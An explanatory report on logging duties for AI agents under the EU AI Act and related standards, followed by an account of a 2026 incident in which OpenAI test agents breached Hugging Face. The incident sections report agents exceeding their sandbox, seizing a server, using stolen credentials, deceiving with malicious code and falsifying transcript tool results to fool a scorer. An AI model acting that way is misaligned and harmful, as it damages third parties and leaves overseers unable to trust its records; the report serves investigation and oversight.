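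Under European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to include events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
2. helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
3. helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

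For most systems, the article doesn't prescribe a format, a list of fields or protection against tampering. It doesn't mention sampling either, but a company that kept only one trace in ten would find it hard to argue that its log could be used to identify risky situations.

The only list of required fields is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. OpenTelemetry has a standard place for all of these except the people, though recording the input is opt-in.

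The table applies the general duties to the instalment agent, assuming that its trace uses the same attributes as the refund trace.

| Duty | Standard attributes that help | No standard attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify risky situations | `error.type`; tool arguments and results; `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, if the shop runs a check | What the program did after a failed check |
| Identify substantial modifications | `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Whether the provider had planned and assessed the change |
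| Monitor the system after release | Span times, token counts, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Complaints and later corrections |
| Monitor its operation | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | A person's approval, refusal or override |
| Keep logs long enough | None | The deletion date and who controls the logs |
| Report serious incidents | Trace identifier, span times | The harm, and when the provider learned of it |

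Most of the attributes in the middle column are Recommended or Opt-In, so a trace can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still be of little use for Article 12. A guide by the AAI Institute also links Article 12 to records of which data and which training run produced a model, and even a full agent trace doesn't contain those records.

### How long to keep logs, and who can see them

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep their logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws can change that period, and a system's purpose may call for a longer one. According to Help Net Security, financial firms can include these logs in the records they already keep under financial services rules.

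The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that built the instalment agent for its own use would be both provider and deployer. The shop's 90-day retention period would be too short, and so would the supplier's 14 days if the supplier had the same duty.

Both articles cover only logs the company controls. The shop controls its own traces but not the policy agent's, so it could comply while the supplier deleted the only record of why the policy agent approved something. The shop would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep the policy agent's traces for as long as the shop keeps its own.

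Article 73 requires a provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A report made on time could still arrive after the supplier had deleted its traces. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who immediately rewrites a faulty agent's instructions could therefore cause a legal problem as well as lose evidence.

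The overpaid refund wouldn't be a serious incident under the Act, which limits the term to events such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under Article 21, an authority can demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request. The shop's insurer isn't an authority, so it would need a contract or a court order to see them.

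### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft

Two standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act.

Neither imposes a common trace format. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard, suggests that a log entry can include a time, a source, an event type, a severity and the data itself. Companies must choose which events to log according to risk. They must make connections between events traceable only if managing the risk requires it and it is technically feasible. OpenTelemetry's spans would fit this model, as would many other formats.

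The draft also requires a company to document how it decided which events were relevant, how precise its timestamps are, how privacy limits the log, and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. Under the last requirement, the shop would have to state whether its agent keeps paying refunds when logging fails.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, covers the draft's later clauses. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. For errors, the log must include failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. These records would help with a crashed payment tool, but the refund produced no error. User requests and their outcomes can also trigger entries, so a log that followed the draft could contain both the customer's request and the payment. It would include the amounts, 48 and 480 dollars, only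 if the company chose to record that much detail.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft of May 2026, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct a system's operation well enough for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without showing which company should pay for a mistake.

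The draft also defines harm narrowly, as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those, so losing 432 dollars normally wouldn't count. But the draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a company could log a missing approval, which an ordinary trace doesn't show.

For some systems, the draft would require companies to keep logs for much longer than six months. If a known hazard could cause irreversible harm, the company would have to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a system that rejects job applicants, that could take years.

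Neither standard was ready to rely on in late 2026:

| Date | Status |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Members voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Spring 2026 | ISO/IEC 24970 became a final draft; prEN 18229-1 went out for public comment |
| July 2026 | Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed both as under development |
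| September 2026 | StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft |
| November 2026 | DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, named an ISO/IEC edition of 2026 but still marked the European version as a final draft |

DIN's title suggests, but doesn't confirm, that ISO had published its edition or was about to. CEN planned to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The standard could appear sooner, because a temporary measure lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

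A published standard gives companies legal protection only after the European Commission has reviewed it and decided to list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

### Can OpenTelemetry traces prove compliance?

Naik and colleagues claim that a company can get much of its compliance evidence as a by-product of running its AI system. Their product, Traccia, labels each OpenTelemetry record with a related article of the Act. It then combines these records with incident reports and human reviews in an "evidence package", a single file with a hash.

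They demonstrate this with a loan approval assistant, which would be high-risk under Annex III. It works in four steps:

1. The developer registers the assistant and declares it high-risk.
2. One guardrail blocks attempts to manipulate the model. Another detects personal data and masks it.
3. The model makes a recommendation. Traccia records the model, the time taken, the token counts, and hashes of the input and output.
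4. A person reviews the trace and approves or rejects the decision. Compliance staff also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and Traccia exports the package.

This shows that OpenTelemetry records can be used in a compliance process, but it is a weak test. Naik and colleagues present only one illustrative application and report no measurements of missing records, wrong labels or undetected guardrail failures. No outside auditor or regulator assessed the package. The researchers also compare Traccia with eight other platforms, but they chose the four criteria themselves, and two match Traccia's main selling points.

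The Traccia paper says developers don't need to add special compliance code, but the developer in its example has to declare the risk level and mark the guardrails. The article labels don't prove much either, because Traccia could label a payment span as evidence for Article 12 even if the span didn't record the amount.

Traccia's settings could also undermine the evidence. By default, it limits span nesting to ten levels, so it could miss the deepest steps of a long delegation chain. It deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan but keeps governance records separately. If a plan kept raw traces for less than six months, the package might outlast the logs that Articles 19 and 26(6) require. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that Traccia doesn't replace a company's compliance process and that legal conformity is outside its scope.

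### Rule 17a-4 as a yardstick

US law has much stricter record-keeping requirements for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep many business records for three or six years, depending on the type. A related rule requires each order record to include details such as the terms of the order, the account and the time. The AI Act has no comparable list for a credit decision.

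The SEC once required firms to keep electronic records in "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which prevents anyone from changing or erasing them during the retention period. The SEC's amendment, published in the Federal Register (2022), lets firms use either WORM storage or a system that allows changes but keeps a complete audit trail. Firms have had to comply with the amended rule since 3 May 2023.

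FINRA (2022), which oversees US broker-dealers, explains that the audit trail must include every modification and deletion, with the date, the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The SEC requires the system to be able to recreate the original record.

Suppose the shop had to follow this rule for its agent's messages, and an employee tried to add the customer's 48 dollars to the request that the policy agent received. WORM storage would reject the edit. An audit-trail system would accept it but keep the original wording and the time of the change. A hash chain could show that the text had changed but couldn't restore the original.

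Like a hash chain, Rule 17a-4 preserves records whether or not they are true, and the audit trail stays on a system that the firm runs or pays for. The rule is strong partly because regulators inspect these firms and can fine them.

A brokerage firm would not automatically have to keep its AI agent's whole trace. It would have to keep the order, and probably the agent's messages to the customer, but perhaps not a span that only counts tokens.

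### Singapore's framework and US state laws

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor agents after release. For the shop, payments would be an obvious action to require approval for. The framework is more relevant to the refund agent than the AI Act's logging articles, because it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. But it is voluntary, so an insurer couldn't use it to demand the shop's logs.

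US state laws on frontier AI cover developers of the most powerful models, whereas the shop only uses one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California normally gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

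Neither law specifies what a company that runs an agent must record about each action. A frontier developer may still need detailed logs to meet its reporting duty. In California, for example, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer would struggle to establish this from logs that contain only names and token counts.

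### Logging against data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Where data protection law sets a different retention period from Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act, that period applies.

For a high-risk agent, the shop can justify its logs as a legal obligation. The Act doesn't require logs for the refund agent, so the shop would need another legal basis for keeping them, most likely its legitimate interest in preventing mistakes and resolving disputes. That interest could justify recording the orders and amounts for each refund, but it is a weaker argument for keeping whole conversations for years in case one becomes important.

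The shop could set a different retention period for each kind of data. For example, it could keep payment records for as long as accounting law requires and delete most conversations after six months. If a customer or supplier disputes a payment, the shop could suspend deletion of that conversation, because the GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims. To do this, the shop must notice the dispute before the conversation is deleted.

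Masking personal data only partly solves the problem. Traccia finds personal data by matching patterns in the text, which works well for email addresses but probably not for the private details that customers volunteer.

Traces can also be used to monitor employees. A coding agent's trace may show when a developer worked, what she asked and how often she made mistakes. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose employer had read his messages. Among other failings, the national courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. The shop should therefore tell its staff what its traces record before it uses them, and limit who can search them by employee name. An AI system that evaluated the shop's managers from their approval times could fall under Annex III, which covers the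 monitoring of workers' performance.

The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The manager blamed for approving a payment could use this right to ask for the record of her approval, including how long she took and how many requests she had that hour. The shop could withhold other people's details, but it couldn't refuse just because the record made it look bad.

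## What investigators could reconstruct from agent records in 2026

The overpaid refund is a made-up example, but in the summer of 2026 investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of real agents had done. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

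Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

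### Who held which records

| Records | Held by | Outsiders who read them | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 17,000 events from the intrusion | Hugging Face | Forensic specialists it hired | Which model was acting, and why |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, tool results and reasoning | OpenAI | The METR and Redwood researchers, on OpenAI's premises | Times of individual actions; some lost activity |
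| A copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries | OpenAI | The same researchers | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Security alerts and server records | OpenAI | Unclear; the security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings | A connection to Hugging Face, until 20 July |

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, it blamed "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed the events without knowing which model was behind them. Only OpenAI's transcripts could show that about 700 separate agents had taken part.

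### How long detection took

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems, according to the blogger Dubach. OpenAI had earlier warnings but took longer to understand them. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
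| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The server that carried the board had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the server offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the test that day |
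| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and compared evidence |

OpenAI connected its agents to the breach nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. The companies did not need a shared trace identifier because some of the same ordinary values appeared in both companies' records. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials because it had already replaced them, and it had found the same OpenAI server name and outside storage account in its own investigation.

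Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". But OpenAI's own dates support the harsher description. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise its existence or importance in early July. Better logging wouldn't have fixed this, because the information had already reached people at the company.

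The transcripts also contained the agents' reasoning, in which they often openly discussed that the attack was outside their task. Yet the alert of 19 July came from a tool that watches account activity. OpenAI had used automated monitoring of reasoning mostly on its internal coding agents, and less on research tests like this one. It now claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check it.

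### Access on OpenAI's terms

The outside researchers depended on OpenAI for almost everything they read. They worked on its premises for six days over three visits and couldn't search its systems themselves, although they could ask for more data and interview staff. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the agents' later activity against its infrastructure. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the history of missed warnings.

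OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. In return, the researchers could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they state that it hadn't. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

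METR had called for broader investigations after the incident. According to The Decoder, these would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and could take weeks or months. The August investigation didn't cover training. Investigators also couldn't replay the attack with the main model, an internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was sensible containment, but it prevented the best test of cause and effect.

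### How the first samples fell short

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | The same, about 285 in total | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | 1.2 million |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this set missed, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

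OpenAI used a simpler rule for the third visit, supplying every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that these agents had written well over 95 per cent of the board's messages, and that the records contained a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

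This check worked because the board and the transcripts recorded many of the same events separately, like the shop's spans and the payment company's accounts. The check is weaker because OpenAI supplied both records. The researchers saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they also relied on its assurance that it hadn't.

The larger set changed the researchers' findings as well as their confidence in them. They discovered only during the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool results in the transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published without knowing this.

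### Having a model read the transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person over 30 years to read full-time, so the researchers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The researchers ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. A model flagged relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up their conclusions. The researchers checked what they could, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages, and nobody had time to read much of the final analysis for three of the searches.

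The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They could also describe bad behaviour too generously. When an agent sent malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the model that summarised the episode didn't make the deception clear.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Having another company's model read the transcripts too would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its own systems or let that model into them.

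### Would the board appear in a span tree?

Neither report specifies the format of OpenAI's transcripts or whether its systems produced spans, so what follows is inference. If each agent had its own trace and content capture was on, a message would appear in the writer's trace as a tool call and in each reader's trace as part of a tool result. No parent identifier would link these traces, because none of the agents had started the others.

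A span link could connect them if the message contained the writer's trace and span identifiers. The agents had no reason to include these identifiers and used names they made up. There would also be too many links to manage. An agent that listed the board received thousands of entries at once, and by the evening of 9 July one such listing was 14 megabytes. OpenTelemetry allows 128 links per span by default, and most of the possible links would lead to messages that the agent ignored.

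The researchers had to work out afterwards which agents had acted on which other agents' messages. For each section of a transcript, a model picked the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read and acted on. Software then matched writers with readers. This produced about 110,000 seemingly separate messages, but that count is too high, probably because it includes failed attempts to post.

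One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed work on. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. With a separate span tree for each agent, those nine would appear to have chosen their tasks independently.

The names on the board were also unreliable on their own, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but investigators needed the transcripts to tell which agent run had used it.

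### Missing and falsified entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between, which even a minimal span would include. OpenAI told the researchers it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. But it supplied exact times for 20 actions, so the information probably existed somewhere in its systems.

The researchers estimated the remaining times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. But the largest error was about nine hours, enough to put two important events in the wrong order.

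Some activity was missing entirely from the transcripts. OpenAI's test system sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its transcript and its memory of that period. Messages it had already posted stayed on the board, and one agent later found its own messages and didn't remember writing them. Other transcripts ended too early. One agent had started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

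At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents falsified the calls because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers can't rule out better forgeries.

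The agents' reasoning often exposed these entries, because in it the agents described what they were trying to do and made little effort to hide it. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed them, since they were already false when they were recorded. Reasoning text is unreliable in other ways, but here it was better evidence than the accompanying tool results.

The copy of the message board may also be unreliable because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to make deleting or editing messages feasible. The researchers found only failed attempts to do so, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

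### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Neither report explains the difference, though both could be right if the graders and monitors use other records, or if OpenAI meant attempts to change a log after the event.

The two accounts also disagree about motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many already thought their tasks were impossible. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the model doing the analysis labeled about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The researchers hadn't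 checked these labels carefully and found that the two motives often overlapped.

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motives from their actions. One of its employees, Adrien Carreira, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face could judge from its records how cautiously the agents behaved, but it couldn't tell from them that the agents were trying to fool a scorer at OpenAI.

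The timelines don't quite match either. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while the outside researchers put it at about 23:00. The researchers describe an agent making test entries about seven hours before it posted its first message, so OpenAI probably counted one of those tests as the first message. A server log would record a test entry and a message as the same kind of write, so investigators would need the transcript to tell which the agent intended.

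The records differ more on when the agents accessed a rented machine that they used as a base. Dubach reports that the timeline from Hugging Face, the victim, shows the agents running a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. The table from OpenAI, the developer, lists the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. If both refer to the same machine, Hugging Face's timeline puts the access over seven hours earlier.

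It is also unclear whether the messages on the earlier board survived. The outside researchers write that OpenAI's move to a new server on 6 July erased them. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage, and its table includes messages from May and June. The messages therefore seem to have survived, but the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the move.

A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The outside researchers couldn't find out why, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention the stoppage. OpenAI also doesn't estimate what share of its records is missing, which is known only because the outside researchers measured it.

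The companies have also revised their public statements. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several changes, including OpenAI's later statement that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are a good sign because they preserve a record of what each organisation knew at the time. An insurer would want the earlier versions for the same reason.

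### Two longer delays

OpenAI did not learn until August that the Australian Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. Closer monitoring could have alerted OpenAI sooner, but the delay after that depended on when OpenAI decided, or was obliged, to tell the government.

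In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches that occurred during evaluations dating back to April. Delays like these matter because the affected organisation may hold the only record the developer can't edit. If the Australian government had kept its access logs for 90 days, as the refund shop does, it would have had six days left to save them. Under the same limit, any logs from April would have expired by 29 July.
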